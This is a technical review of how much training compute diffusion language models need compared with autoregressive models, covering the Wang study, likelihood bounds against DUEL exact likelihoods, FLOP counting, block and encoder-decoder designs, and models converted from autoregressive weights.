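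RePlaid needed 27 times as much compute as autoregression to reach the same loss, or 20 times with self-conditioning. Self-conditioning sends a quarter of the training examples through the network one extra time. For those examples, this adds about 2N operations per token to the usual 6N, which raises total compute by 8.3 per cent. The self-conditioned runs were shortened to compensate, so the improvement from 27 to 20 already accounts for the extra compute.

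They also checked whether the unusual 16-number embeddings gave RePlaid an unfair advantage. Masked diffusion and RePlaid each got worse with the other's embeddings and optimiser settings, so each kept its own.

The fall from 64 to 20 has at least two causes: RePlaid is a better model than the original Plaid, and the protocol changed. On OpenWebText, with models of about 0.1 billion parameters, the original Plaid reached a perplexity of 24.4 and RePlaid 22.1, a difference of 0.10 nats. On Wang and colleagues' autoregressive line, reducing the loss by that much would take a little less than twice the compute. The better model would then explain a little less than a factor of two of the 3.2-fold fall, and the rest would come from the new protocol's longer sequences, larger budgets and different text. This estimate is rough because the scaling sweep didn't include the original Plaid.

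The multiples also apply only to models of the best size for their compute budget, and over-training can change which diffusion model does better. For a fixed model size, masked diffusion has the lower loss at first. The two methods reach the same loss when RePlaid has used 3.1 times its optimal compute for that size and masked diffusion has used 6.9 times its own, and RePlaid does better after that. Masked diffusion's lower multiple, 14 against 20, therefore doesn't mean that it is the better choice for a small, heavily trained model.

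### The Wang study

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 1,741 training runs that took about 136,000 GPU-hours, including evaluation. The ten variants were an autoregressive model, masked diffusion over the full text, and block diffusion with blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens in each of two network designs. They trained each variant at five compute budgets (6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 6 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs). At each budget, they used seven to ten model sizes per variant, from a range of 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters, excluding the vocabulary matrices.

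Most of the recipe came from Nie and colleagues, including the text, tokenizer, sequence length, network and learning rate. The two changes in training were that the diffusion models used the lower-variance loss and that each run's length depended on a full count of FLOPs, including attention and the output layer. The team scored every model on the same 49,152 held-out sequences. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, full-text masked diffusion, scored by its likelihood bound, needed 17.8 times the compute of autoregression to reach the same loss.

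The number of runs makes this figure look more precise than it is, because about 83 per cent of them went into finding the best layout for one of the block diffusion designs. The comparison between masked diffusion and autoregression uses seven model sizes for each method at every compute budget.

All the runs used a single random seed, so there is no direct measure of how much the losses vary by chance, but the results for individual models give some idea. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the bound for the masked model was 2.853 nats with 472 million parameters, 2.857 with 666 million and 2.840 with 944 million. On a smooth U-shaped curve, the loss wouldn't rise and then fall again. The drop of 0.016 nats between the last two sizes would change the compute multiple by about 10 per cent. Fitting a parabola to all seven sizes averages out some, but not all, of this noise. The fitted power laws add a little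 more error, since they miss the measured optimal loss by up to 0.5 per cent, which would change the multiple by about 8 per cent.

Another weakness is that Wang and colleagues trained every model with the same batch size and peak learning rate, to stay close to the study they were revisiting. They acknowledge that this can distort a scaling law, as Porian and colleagues found for autoregressive models. It could also favour one kind of model if the shared settings suit it better.

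### Two ways of reading the multiple

There are two ways to calculate a compute multiple from the fitted lines. Wang and colleagues start with the diffusion model's loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and use the autoregressive line to find the budget that gives the same loss. In the example above, that budget was 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, within the range they measured.

According to Wang and colleagues, Nie and colleagues went the other way. They started from the autoregressive loss and extended the diffusion line until it came down to that value. With the same fits, this gives

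C_D = (57.87/2.378)^(1/0.0659) ≈ 1.08 × 10²¹ FLOPs

The multiple is then 10.8 instead of 12.7. The calculation depends on extrapolating the diffusion line to almost 11 times the compute of the largest run.

The two readings differ because the diffusion line is slightly steeper, which makes the multiple smaller at a loss of 2.378 than at 2.783. Wang and colleagues report 12.8 for their own method and 10.5 for the extrapolation, a difference of 22 per cent and the largest for any of their variants. For masked diffusion scored by the bound, the two multiples are 17.8 and 16.5. The second is the appropriate comparison for Nie and colleagues' 16, and is close to it.

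Reading backwards avoids most, but not all, of the extrapolation. A multiple of 17.8 puts the matching autoregressive budget at 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, just below the smallest in the study. Lower diffusion budgets require extending the autoregressive line much further down. Across all five budgets, the multiple for the bound varies between 16.3 and 17.8 with no clear trend, so its decimal place means little.

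The result also depends on the formula used for the line. Yang and colleagues, following Sahoo and colleagues, fitted power laws to perplexity instead of loss. With a power law in loss, ten times the compute always lowers the loss by the same percentage, whereas with a power law in perplexity it always lowers the loss by the same number of nats. Both are nearly straight over a narrow range of budgets, but they diverge outside it.

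The effect is easy to calculate from Wang and colleagues' results. Take their fitted losses at the smallest and largest budgets, and connect them with each kind of line:

| Score for masked diffusion | Reading | Power law in loss | Power law in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | Back along the autoregressive line | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Likelihood bound | Forward along the diffusion line | 16.7 | 10.6 |
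| Exact likelihood | Back along the autoregressive line | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Exact likelihood | Forward along the diffusion line | 10.8 | 7.4 |

Fitting a power law to perplexity instead of loss hardly changes the backward reading but lowers the forward reading by about a third. Under the perplexity fit, ten times the compute lowers the bound for masked diffusion by 0.44 nats and the autoregressive loss by only 0.37. The forward reading extends the diffusion line at that 0.44-nat rate, so the line reaches the autoregressive loss at too little compute.

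Wang and colleagues' check at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs suggests that the power law in loss is safer than the line based on perplexity. The best autoregressive loss was 1.1 per cent above the first and nearly twice as far above the second.

These choices could explain part of the remaining disagreement over masked diffusion. Two studies found a compute multiple of 14 and the third found 17.8, although all three used the lower-variance loss and the same text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the network, because they used a standard language-model transformer and the other two teams used the diffusion transformer. But a team that fitted perplexity and read the multiple forwards would get a lower figure than theirs even from identical models. The gap between 14 and 17.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 per cent in loss.

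## Exact likelihoods and likelihood bounds

Wang and colleagues reduced the compute multiple of masked diffusion from 17.8 to 12.8 just by replacing the likelihood bound with an exact likelihood. But the exact likelihood depends on the order in which a model fills in tokens, and the method doesn't work for uniform or continuous diffusion. The published multiples also assume slow generation.

### The bound as an average over random orders

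For masked diffusion, the bound is the fill-in-the-blank loss, scaled up to the full text by 1/t and averaged over all masking rates t:

bound = average over t and maskings of [(1/t) × the sum of −ln p(token | visible tokens) over the masked positions]

The masked diffusion objective is also the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in a random order. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2021) gives the likelihood bound for random orders, and *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves the equivalence.

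A counting argument shows why. In a text of L tokens, take one masked token and one particular set of n visible tokens. At masking rate t, the chance of exactly this masking is (1 − t)^n × t^(L−n). Multiplying by 1/t and averaging over t gives the weight of this prediction in the bound:

∫₀¹ (1 − t)^n × t^(L−n−1) dt = n! × (L − n − 1)! / L!

A random order produces the same prediction when the n visible tokens come first, in any arrangement, followed by the predicted token and then the other L − n − 1 tokens, in any arrangement. This happens in n! × (L − n − 1)! of the L! possible orders, so the prediction has the same weight in both averages. Since this holds for every prediction, the two averages are equal.

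With three tokens there are only six orders. Suppose that a masked diffusion model gives "The cat sat" these (invented) probabilities, each conditional on the tokens already revealed:

| Order | Probabilities | Product | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, cat, sat | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.25 | 0.00250 | 5.99 |
| The, sat, cat | 0.20 × 0.04 × 0.10 | 0.00080 | 7.13 |
| cat, The, sat | 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.00100 | 6.91 |
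| cat, sat, The | 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 0.00100 | 6.91 |
| sat, The, cat | 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.10 | 0.00040 | 7.82 |
| sat, cat, The | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.50 | 0.00025 | 8.29 |

The bound is the average of the last column, 7.18 nats, or 2.39 per token. The loss in left-to-right order is 5.99 nats, or 2.00 per token.

Two effects make up this difference. If the model generated text in a random order, the probability of "The cat sat" would be the average of the six products, 0.00099, which is a loss of 6.92 nats. The bound is 0.26 nats higher because it averages the logarithms instead of the probabilities. The two averages agree only if the text has the same probability in every order. This would hold for a perfectly consistent network, since p(The) × p(cat | The) and p(cat) × p(The | cat) are two ways of writing the same probability, but trained networks are not perfectly consistent. The remaining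 0.92 nats come from the choice of order, because this model predicts best from left to right.

A text of 2,048 tokens has far too many orders for anyone to average the products directly. Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, instead found a limit on the other side of the random-order loss. A straight line that touches the logarithm curve never falls below it, so for a text with true probability p and any positive guess b,

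loss ≥ −ln b − (p/b − 1)

In the example, a guess of 0.0008 gives 7.13 − 0.24 = 6.89 nats, so the true random-order loss lies between 6.89 and 7.18. A better guess narrows the range, and an autoregressive model trained on the same text can supply one. Because p is not inside a logarithm here, averaging the products over a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate of the lower limit.

Ivanov and colleagues applied this to trained block diffusion models. Even the most favourable loss in the range was worse than the exact loss of the autoregressive baseline, so a loose bound can't explain the whole gap. But this result is for random orders, and the large masked diffusion models don't generate text in a random order.

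### How DUEL scores a text

LLaDA, for example, can reveal the position where the network is most confident of its prediction. Given the same visible tokens, this rule always picks the same position, even though the sampler may still draw the token itself at random. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, used this to calculate an exact likelihood. (The name stands for Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood.)

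DUEL replays generation on a text that is already known:

1. Start with every position masked and run the network.
2. Let the rule pick a position.
3. Record −ln of the probability that the network gives to the true token there.
4. Reveal the true token, run the network again and return to step 2 until no masks remain.

The loss is the sum of the recorded values. If the rule picks the three positions in the example from left to right, the loss is 5.99 nats. The other five orders contribute nothing to the likelihood because the sampler could never produce this text in those orders. The order may differ for another text.

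The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, even though each text has its own order. At the first position the rule picks, the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1. For each of those tokens, the rule picks the next position using only the visible tokens, and the probabilities there also add up to 1. Each step therefore splits the total of 1 into smaller shares, and every complete text receives exactly one of them.

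This would fail if the rule for choosing the order depended on the hidden tokens. Suppose a language has four possible texts. One order gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Scoring each text by the order that gives it the higher probability yields 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so the losses would be too low.

A DUEL loss can be higher than the bound, because it is computed for a different way of generating text. In the example, a rule that revealed "sat", then "cat", then "The" would have a loss of 8.29 nats, above the bound of 7.18. This occasionally happens with real models. Turok and colleagues compared the two scores for three models on seven datasets that the models had not trained on, and DUEL was lower in 20 of the 21 cases. In Wang and colleagues' results, DUEL was slightly higher for a few models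 that were much too large or too small for their compute budget.

The method is also slow, since a text of 2,048 tokens needs 2,048 passes through the network. For the full-text masked models, Wang and colleagues spent 8,384 GPU-hours on DUEL scoring, 3.5 times as many as they spent on training.

### The same models with a new score

Wang and colleagues scored all their diffusion models both ways, using the rule that reveals the most confident position first. These are the compute multiples at 10²⁰ FLOPs for full-text masked diffusion and for block diffusion in the ordinary network design:

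| Model | Likelihood bound | DUEL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text masked diffusion | 17.8 | 12.8 | 28% |
| Block diffusion, b = 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 42% |
| Block diffusion, b = 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 43% |
| Block diffusion, b = 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 42% |
| Block diffusion, b = 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 35% |

The four block diffusion models that use the study's other network design also improved, by 29 to 36 per cent. For full-text masked diffusion, the drop from 17.8 to 12.8 corresponds to only about 0.06 nats, or 2 per cent of the loss.

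Turok and colleagues ran a similar test on the models that Nie and colleagues released with their original study. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the multiple fell from 15.9 to 9.4. Turok and colleagues calculated these multiples by extending the diffusion line forwards to the autoregressive loss. Calculated the same way, Wang and colleagues' figures are 16.5 and 10.5. The two studies are not fully independent because they share a senior author, Volodymyr Kuleshov, but they used different trained models and different rules, with Turok and colleagues revealing the tokens from left to right.

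Wang and colleagues call about a third of the reported gap an artefact of the evaluation. That is fair for a model that will generate text in the order that DUEL scores. But switching to the DUEL score replaces a bound with an exact value and also a random order with a chosen one, and neither study shows how much each change contributes.

A lower loss could matter little in practice if it came from raising the likelihood of good and bad text equally. Multiple-choice tests can check for this, because the model's answer is the option scored as most likely. Across eight benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, DUEL raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for full-text masked diffusion and by 0.8 to 1.1 points for the block diffusion models.

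Turok and colleagues found larger gains for LLaDA on six tasks. The same network averaged 54.3 per cent accuracy with the bound, 56.8 with DUEL's exact score when the most confident position came first, and 58.5 with the exact score from left to right. They kept only tasks whose answers average about 18 tokens or more, because the order hardly matters in a short answer, so these gains are probably larger than usual.

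### One token at a time

All these DUEL results assume that the model reveals one token per pass. It then needs at least as many passes as an autoregressive model, which removes the main attraction of diffusion. To be faster, it has to reveal several tokens per pass, and it draws those tokens independently.

That changes the probability of the text. Suppose the model in the example reveals "The" first and then "cat" and "sat" together. It must predict "sat" without "cat" as context, so the text has a probability of 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0004. The loss is 7.82 nats instead of 5.99, although the network hasn't changed.

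DUEL can score this kind of generation exactly too, as long as the rule for choosing the positions is deterministic. Turok and colleagues did so for a block diffusion model with 110 million parameters and b = 16, on texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Tokens per pass | Perplexity, most confident first | Perplexity, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 34.7 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 109.0 |
| 8 | 165.5 | 240.3 |

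The bound gives a perplexity of 23.5 whatever the speed, so it slightly overstates the perplexity of the slowest generation and greatly understates that of faster generation. When the model fills in the position it is most confident about first, going from one token per pass to two adds 0.46 nats, about seven times what this model gained from the change of score. Larger models may lose less than this small one, but the multiple of 12.8 clearly can't be combined with the speed of parallel generation as if both described the same model in use.

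Left-to-right order is the best choice when the model generates one token per pass. It is the worst at every faster setting, because the model then draws neighbouring tokens independently even though they depend strongly on each other. The 9.4 that Turok and colleagues measured from left to right is therefore an even poorer guide to fast generation than Wang and colleagues' figure.

DUEL cannot compute exact likelihoods for many fast samplers. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain that fast generation relies on methods that can correct errors, because tokens drawn in the same step can conflict. One such method masks some of the revealed tokens again and has the network replace them. The sampler can then reach the same text by many routes, and the text's probability is again a sum that nobody can calculate. The same problem arises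 when the sampler picks positions at random.

### Comparing different kinds of diffusion

DUEL requires a process that sets each token once and never changes it. Uniform diffusion can change a token several times, and continuous diffusion works with noisy vectors until the end, so researchers still rely on likelihood bounds for both. Sahoo and colleagues therefore trust perplexity only for comparisons within one family of diffusion models.

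Each bound averages over the hidden paths from noise to text, which differ between model families. In masked diffusion, a path is the order in which positions are unmasked. In uniform diffusion, it also includes the wrong tokens that appear along the way, and in continuous diffusion it consists of noisy vectors. So there is no reason to expect the three bounds to lie equally far above the true loss.

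The differences in loss behind these multiples are small. On Wang and colleagues' autoregressive line, the multiples of 23 for uniform diffusion and 14 for masked diffusion correspond to losses about 3 per cent apart. Rescoring block diffusion with b = 32 lowered its loss by about the same amount, so a somewhat looser bound for uniform diffusion could explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues' multiples of 20 for continuous diffusion and 22 for uniform diffusion correspond to losses only about 0.6 per cent apart. The multiple of 32 for the hybrid Eso-LM is easier to interpret, because Sahoo and colleagues scored it with the same bound as masked diffusion.

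The bound can rank models in the wrong order even within masked diffusion. Block diffusion in the ordinary design with b = 8 needs 10.1 times as much compute as autoregression by the bound, and the other design with b = 16 needs 9.8 times as much. DUEL reverses the order, giving 5.9 times for the first and 6.3 for the second. Block diffusion with b = 32 also appears barely better than full-text masked diffusion by the bound, but clearly better with DUEL.

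Another problem arises when a loss averages over texts with and without a prompt. Von Rütte and colleagues left the opening of 20 per cent of their texts uncorrupted to teach their models to continue a prompt. Tokens that follow a prompt are usually easier to predict. In the example, "sat" has a loss of 1.39 nats after "The cat", whereas the whole text averages 2.00 nats per token from left to right. If the loss included only the last token of one text in five, the average would fall by 6 per cent, to 1.88, without any improvement in the model. The effect should be smaller in long texts, but even a 1 per cent change would noticeably shift a compute multiple.

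Von Rütte and colleagues also limited the range of noise levels, a compromise between stable training and a tight bound. These choices have little effect on comparisons among their own diffusion models, which all use the same procedure, but matter more when they compare their 10-billion-parameter uniform model with DeepSeek's autoregressive models. They report that it matches the scaling trend of those models, but caution in a footnote that the two sets of values are not directly comparable, so the match is weak evidence that diffusion has caught up.

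## Counting training compute and matching the model design

The rule C = 6ND assigns the same training compute to an autoregressive model and a block diffusion model of the same size trained on the same text, but the block diffusion model needs nearly twice as much. Wang and colleagues counted the operations in full and then changed the design of the diffusion network, which lowered its compute multiple from 12.8 to 7.8 and, in the most favourable case, to 3.0 for a model that works almost entirely from left to right. Many of the largest diffusion models start from a finished autoregressive model to avoid the compute of training from scratch, so their own training budgets are weak evidence of how efficiently diffusion learns.

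### What 6ND leaves out

The 6ND rule covers only operations that involve a parameter. Attention also multiplies the vectors of different tokens by one another. The amount of this work depends on how many pairs of tokens the network compares, which differs between autoregression and diffusion. Wang and colleagues add up three parts for each training text:

| Model | Network body | Attention | Output layer |
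|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6Nn | 6dℓ × n(n + 1) | 6dVn |
| Masked diffusion | 6Nn | 12dℓ × n² | 6dVn |
| Block diffusion | 12Nn | 12dℓ × (n² + nb) | 6dVn |

Here N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary matrices, n the length of the text in tokens, d the network width, ℓ the number of layers, V the vocabulary size and b the block size.

The body of the network uses 6N FLOPs per token, as in the old rule. Block diffusion doubles this because it needs two copies of every text. To repair a block, the network needs the earlier blocks intact, but it also needs corrupted versions of those blocks to learn how to repair them. Arriola and colleagues place the clean and corrupted copies side by side and run both through the network in one pass, so it processes 2n tokens to learn from n.

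For each pair of tokens, an attention layer multiplies two vectors of width d to get a score, then uses the score to weight a third vector. This takes about 4d operations. Training triples this to 12d, just as it triples 2N to 6N. In a text of n tokens, an autoregressive model compares each token with itself and the earlier ones, which makes n(n + 1)/2 pairs, while a masked model compares each token with the whole text, which makes n² pairs.

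In block diffusion, the clean copy contributes (n² + nb)/2 pairs. The corrupted blocks add nb pairs within themselves and (n² − nb)/2 pairs with the clean copies of earlier blocks, for a total of n² + nb.

The output layer turns each final vector into V scores, which takes 2dV operations, or 6dV in training. Block diffusion computes scores only for the corrupted copy, so this part doesn't double.

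One of the models in the study has 113 million parameters, a width of 768 and 12 layers. With texts of 2,048 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and b = 32, the formulas give these costs in billions of FLOPs per token:

| Model | Body | Attention | Output layer | Total | Tokens for 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.678 | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.94 | 6.4 billion |
| Masked diffusion | 0.678 | 0.226 | 0.147 | 1.05 | 5.7 billion |
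| Block diffusion | 1.356 | 0.230 | 0.147 | 1.73 | 3.5 billion |

Under 6ND, all three models would use 0.68 billion FLOPs per token and train on 8.8 billion tokens. With the full count, masked diffusion trains on about 11 per cent fewer tokens than the autoregressive model, and block diffusion trains on about 46 per cent fewer.

These ratios change with the size of the model. A masked model uses 1.17 times as much compute per token as an autoregressive one at 19 million parameters, but only 1.06 times as much at 1.2 billion, because the body grows faster than the attention. For block diffusion, the ratio rises from 1.68 to 1.96 because the doubled body makes up a growing share of the total. Longer texts raise the ratio for masked diffusion. If the 113-million-parameter model trained on texts of 32,768 tokens, the masked version would use 1.69 times as much compute per token as the autoregressive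 one.

Counting compute as 6ND changes the compute multiple much more for block diffusion than for masked diffusion. In a rough recalculation using model sizes near the middle of the study's ranges, the multiple for masked diffusion stays at about 13. The autoregressive model that matches its loss is much smaller, but attention and the output layer, which 6ND omits, take up about the same share of compute in both models, so the omissions nearly cancel. For block diffusion at b = 32, the multiple falls from 9.6 to a little over 5 because 6ND also leaves out the second copy of the text.

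Von Rütte and colleagues avoid the rule differently. They measure model size in FLOPs per token instead of parameters, so compute is size times tokens. However, they leave out the vocabulary matrices.

Even a full count of operations doesn't give the time a run takes on real hardware. In the Wang study, 43 block diffusion runs at b = 32 took 3,901 GPU-hours to train, while 43 autoregressive runs took 1,507, even though three of the autoregressive runs used triple the largest ordinary budget. Software for the unusual attention pattern of block diffusion is probably less efficient than software for ordinary attention. At least with this code, a laboratory that pays by the hour would therefore face a larger gap in cost than in FLOPs.

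### Smaller blocks and a separate encoder

Dividing the text into blocks lowers the multiple of 12.8, and so does giving the clean and corrupted copies separate parts of the network. These are the multiples at 10²⁰ FLOPs, based on exact likelihoods:

| Block size | Ordinary network | Encoder and decoder | Best decoder share of layers | Most tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 12.8 | not tested | – | 2,048 |
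| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 77% | 32 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 72% | 16 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 68% | 8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 64% | 4 |

Blocks help because they reduce what the network has to learn. Full-text masked diffusion has to learn 32 predictions for the four-token sentence "The cat sat down". With two blocks of two tokens, the first block is always visible when the model predicts the second, and the model has to learn only eight predictions. A token in a block of b tokens can appear with 2^(b−1) sets of visible neighbours, which is 8 sets for b = 4 and about 2 billion for b = 32.

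At b = 32, this advantage outweighs the extra compute used by the second copy. The block diffusion model reaches the same loss as the full-text model with 25 per cent less compute, even though a network of the same size trains on only a little over half as many tokens for a given amount of compute.

The other change reduces the compute needed for the second copy. An ordinary block diffusion network sends both copies through every layer. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (Arriola, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers between two modules. An encoder reads the clean copy, and a decoder repairs the corrupted copy while attending to the encoder's output. Each copy passes through only some of the layers, which roughly halves training compute. With six layers in each module, the 113-million-parameter network uses about 1.03 billion FLOPs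 per token instead of 1.73 billion.

At equal compute, the divided network reached a lower loss than the ordinary network at every block size, even though each module is shallower than the original network, which could have reduced quality. It needed 19 per cent less compute at b = 32 and 27 per cent less at b = 4.

The best division gives most of the layers to the decoder, and more of them as blocks get larger. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple rule:

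decoder share ≈ 0.556 + 0.043 × log₂ b

In a 12-layer network, that means nine decoder layers for b = 32 and eight for b = 4. Model size and compute made little difference to this division. A smaller decoder would make generation faster, because the decoder runs at every repair step and the encoder only once per block, which is why Arriola and colleagues had proposed one. A developer may therefore have to give up some of the compute saved in training to get a model that needs less compute to run.

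The measured benefit of each design change depends on the score used. With the likelihood bound, moving from the full text to blocks of 32 lowers the multiple by only 7 per cent, and adding an encoder lowers it by a further 27 per cent.

### How much diffusion remains

The smallest multiples come from the models closest to autoregression. With b = 4, a text of 2,048 tokens has 512 blocks, which the model must generate from left to right. It can choose the order of tokens only within a block. At b = 1 it would have no choice of order, and its training would differ from autoregressive training only in the second copy and the noise from random masking. The fall from 12.8 to 3.0 therefore partly reflects the models becoming less like diffusion models.

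Small blocks also limit speed, since a model can't produce more than b tokens in one pass. At b = 4, the 2,048-token text needs at least 512 passes. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens and averages about 20 tokens per pass, more than any model with b = 16 or less could produce. The 3.0 also assumes one token per pass, so producing all four at once would raise the loss.

The block sizes are a reasonable choice for a busy server. An H100 GPU needs to do about 300 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Generating up to b tokens at once for each of B users takes roughly B × b operations per byte, so 8 users with b = 32, or 32 users with b = 8, come close to 300. Larger blocks would add little speed on such a server, but they might add a good deal for a single user. Wang and colleagues tested no block size between 32 tokens and the full text, so there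 is no compute multiple for a model with blocks as large as DiffusionGemma's.

A much larger model shows the same pattern. In *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower*, Reda, Kamalu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model with 30-billion-parameter components at several block sizes. In the first stage of training, reducing the block size from 128 to 32 raised the average score from 63.6 to 68.6 per cent on programming tests and from 75.7 to 80.6 per cent on mathematics. In a later stage, reducing it from 32 to 16 raised the mathematics score from 82.2 to 85.5 per cent, but going from 16 to 8 made little difference. Small blocks can therefore help large networks too, and can improve test scores as well as likelihood, although this model started from autoregressive weights, which may favour left-to-right generation.

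### Tuning one design more than another

Wang and colleagues also tried several ways of dividing the layers in the encoder-decoder models for each combination of block size, budget and model size, and kept the best result. This took 285 runs at b = 32 and 539 at b = 4, compared with 43 and 40 for ordinary block diffusion.

Keeping the best of several noisy results makes a design look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because the loss hardly changes near the best division. For the three larger block sizes, the simple rule for the decoder share came within 0.005 nats of the best result in 90 of 104 cases. Adding 0.005 nats to the loss would raise the multiple at b = 32 from 7.8 to about 8.0, still well below the ordinary network's 9.6.

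The autoregressive model kept the design of the study that produced the original factor of 16, while diffusion benefited from two rounds of redesign. The comparison is a fair test of whether the old figure still describes current diffusion models, but it doesn't show how the best available diffusion recipe compares with the best available autoregressive one.

All the models shared the same learning rate and batch size, which adds another uncertainty. Because every batch has 524,288 tokens, a model that trains on fewer tokens gets fewer updates. In the 113-million-parameter example, the autoregressive model gets about 12,200 updates and the block diffusion model about 6,600.

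Von Rütte and colleagues found that the best batch size for their diffusion models grew almost in proportion to the number of training tokens, and that the best learning rate depended on the batch size. By that rule, block diffusion should have had smaller batches than a full-text masked model with the same compute.

Random masking, however, makes the updates noisier, and larger batches reduce noise. When Arriola and colleagues trained with b = 1, the variance of the training loss was 1.52 with random masking and 0.11 when they masked every token. They also trained an autoregressive model with batches of random size to imitate the noise, and its perplexity rose by about 1.5, more than half of the gap between autoregression and block diffusion at b = 1. The shared settings could therefore have made diffusion look better or worse than it is, and only tuning each design separately would show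 which.

### Starting from an autoregressive model

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) converts two autoregressive models, Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0, into diffusion models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. It treats the original model as block diffusion with a block size of b = 1, then raises it in steps to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, where one block covers the entire training text. The network then no longer needs a clean copy of the text, so training takes much less compute per token. *LLaDA2.0* does its large-scale training in this form and afterwards reduces the block size to 32, which makes generation more efficient. Most of the training therefore avoids the doubled body compute in the FLOP formula.

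TwoTower starts from two copies of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. One copy processes the clean text and stays frozen, while the other learns to denoise blocks of 16 tokens. This resembles the encoder-decoder design, except that each module is a complete network.

DiffusionGemma uses a single set of weights for both jobs and learns to repair blocks of random tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the original Gemma 4 weights could not do this at all before further training. A moderate amount of training was enough for ordinary answers, but learning to reason at length took much more.

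Continuous diffusion models can also start from autoregressive weights. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, built the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Sigma models this way. They compared a 3-billion-parameter version trained from scratch with one converted from an autoregressive model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The converted version learned faster and reached a lower training loss. Its embeddings had to start from random values because continuous diffusion uses a different kind, so the benefit must have come from the rest of the network. The comparison left out the compute used for the first trillion tokens, so it doesn't show that conversion is more efficient overall.

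*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) proposes that the useful internal representations of text a network learns in autoregressive training carry over, so conversion mainly has to teach it a new way to generate. In support, the paper reports that a training term designed to preserve those representations improved programming results throughout a 200,000-step conversion.

Further autoregressive training can improve a model's performance in diffusion mode. In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral3, an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters, for diffusion on 25 billion tokens. Adding another trillion tokens of autoregressive training before the diffusion training raised the model's average in diffusion mode on six programming and mathematics tests from 57.1 to 62.8 per cent. Keeping an autoregressive loss alongside the diffusion loss raised the average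 further, to 70.3 per cent.

The first of these gains required an extra stage with 40 times as many tokens as the diffusion training itself, so it is inefficient if that stage counts towards the total. The second required no extra text. It suggests that a network learns something from left-to-right prediction that it learns only slowly from diffusion training alone, at least if it began as an autoregressive model.

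### How to count inherited compute

Developers usually report the amount of training used for conversion in tokens, but the compute per token varies. TwoTower's frozen copy only makes predictions, which takes about 2N operations per token, and the copy being trained takes the usual 6N. The total is 8N, a third more than in ordinary training. Sigma processes a clean and a corrupted copy of each sequence with the same network, so it uses about 12N.

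These approximate figures ignore attention and the output layer. Dream's conversion used full-text masked diffusion, so its cost per token is the usual 6N:

| Model | Tokens for the original model | Tokens for conversion | Conversion as a share of original tokens | Conversion as a share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 18 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 3% |
| TwoTower | 25 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 8% | 11% |
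| Sigma | 1 trillion | 0.31 trillion | 31% | 63% |

The TwoTower figure is uncertain. The paper's summary gives 2.1 trillion tokens, but its description of the training gives about 1.4 trillion, and the lower count would reduce the share of compute to 7.5 per cent. Sigma's original model may also have taken more compute than the table shows. Sigma has the same basic network as Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, which had a trillion tokens of autoregressive training on top of Ministral3's own. If Sigma started from that model, the figure of 1 trillion leaves out Ministral3's training.

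DiffusionGemma's conversion used less than 10 per cent of Gemma 4's training tokens, but its share of the compute could be higher. The network processes text both as clean context and as corrupted blocks, and one training stage also requires it to generate answers.

TwoTower shows how much a compute comparison depends on which training is counted. It kept 98.7 per cent of the original autoregressive model's average benchmark score. If only the conversion counts, TwoTower seems to have reached nearly the same quality with a ninth of the compute. That figure is useful to a laboratory that already has the autoregressive model and wants to know how much more compute a diffusion version would take. It is not evidence that diffusion learns nine times faster, because it leaves out the compute used to train the original model.

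With the original training included, producing TwoTower by this route takes about 1.11 times the compute of the autoregressive model. This suggests that a laboratory can get a good diffusion model with little more compute than an autoregressive one needs. But about nine tenths of that compute went into autoregressive training, so the 1.11 isn't comparable to the 12.8 or 7.8 for diffusion from scratch and doesn't show that better engineering has almost closed the gap.

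In *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) object that Dream's figure of 580 billion tokens leaves out the tokens used to train Qwen2.5 7B. They ask researchers to report every model's size and total training tokens. For converted models, separate token counts for the autoregressive and diffusion stages would also help, because the total doesn't show how much of the training was diffusion.

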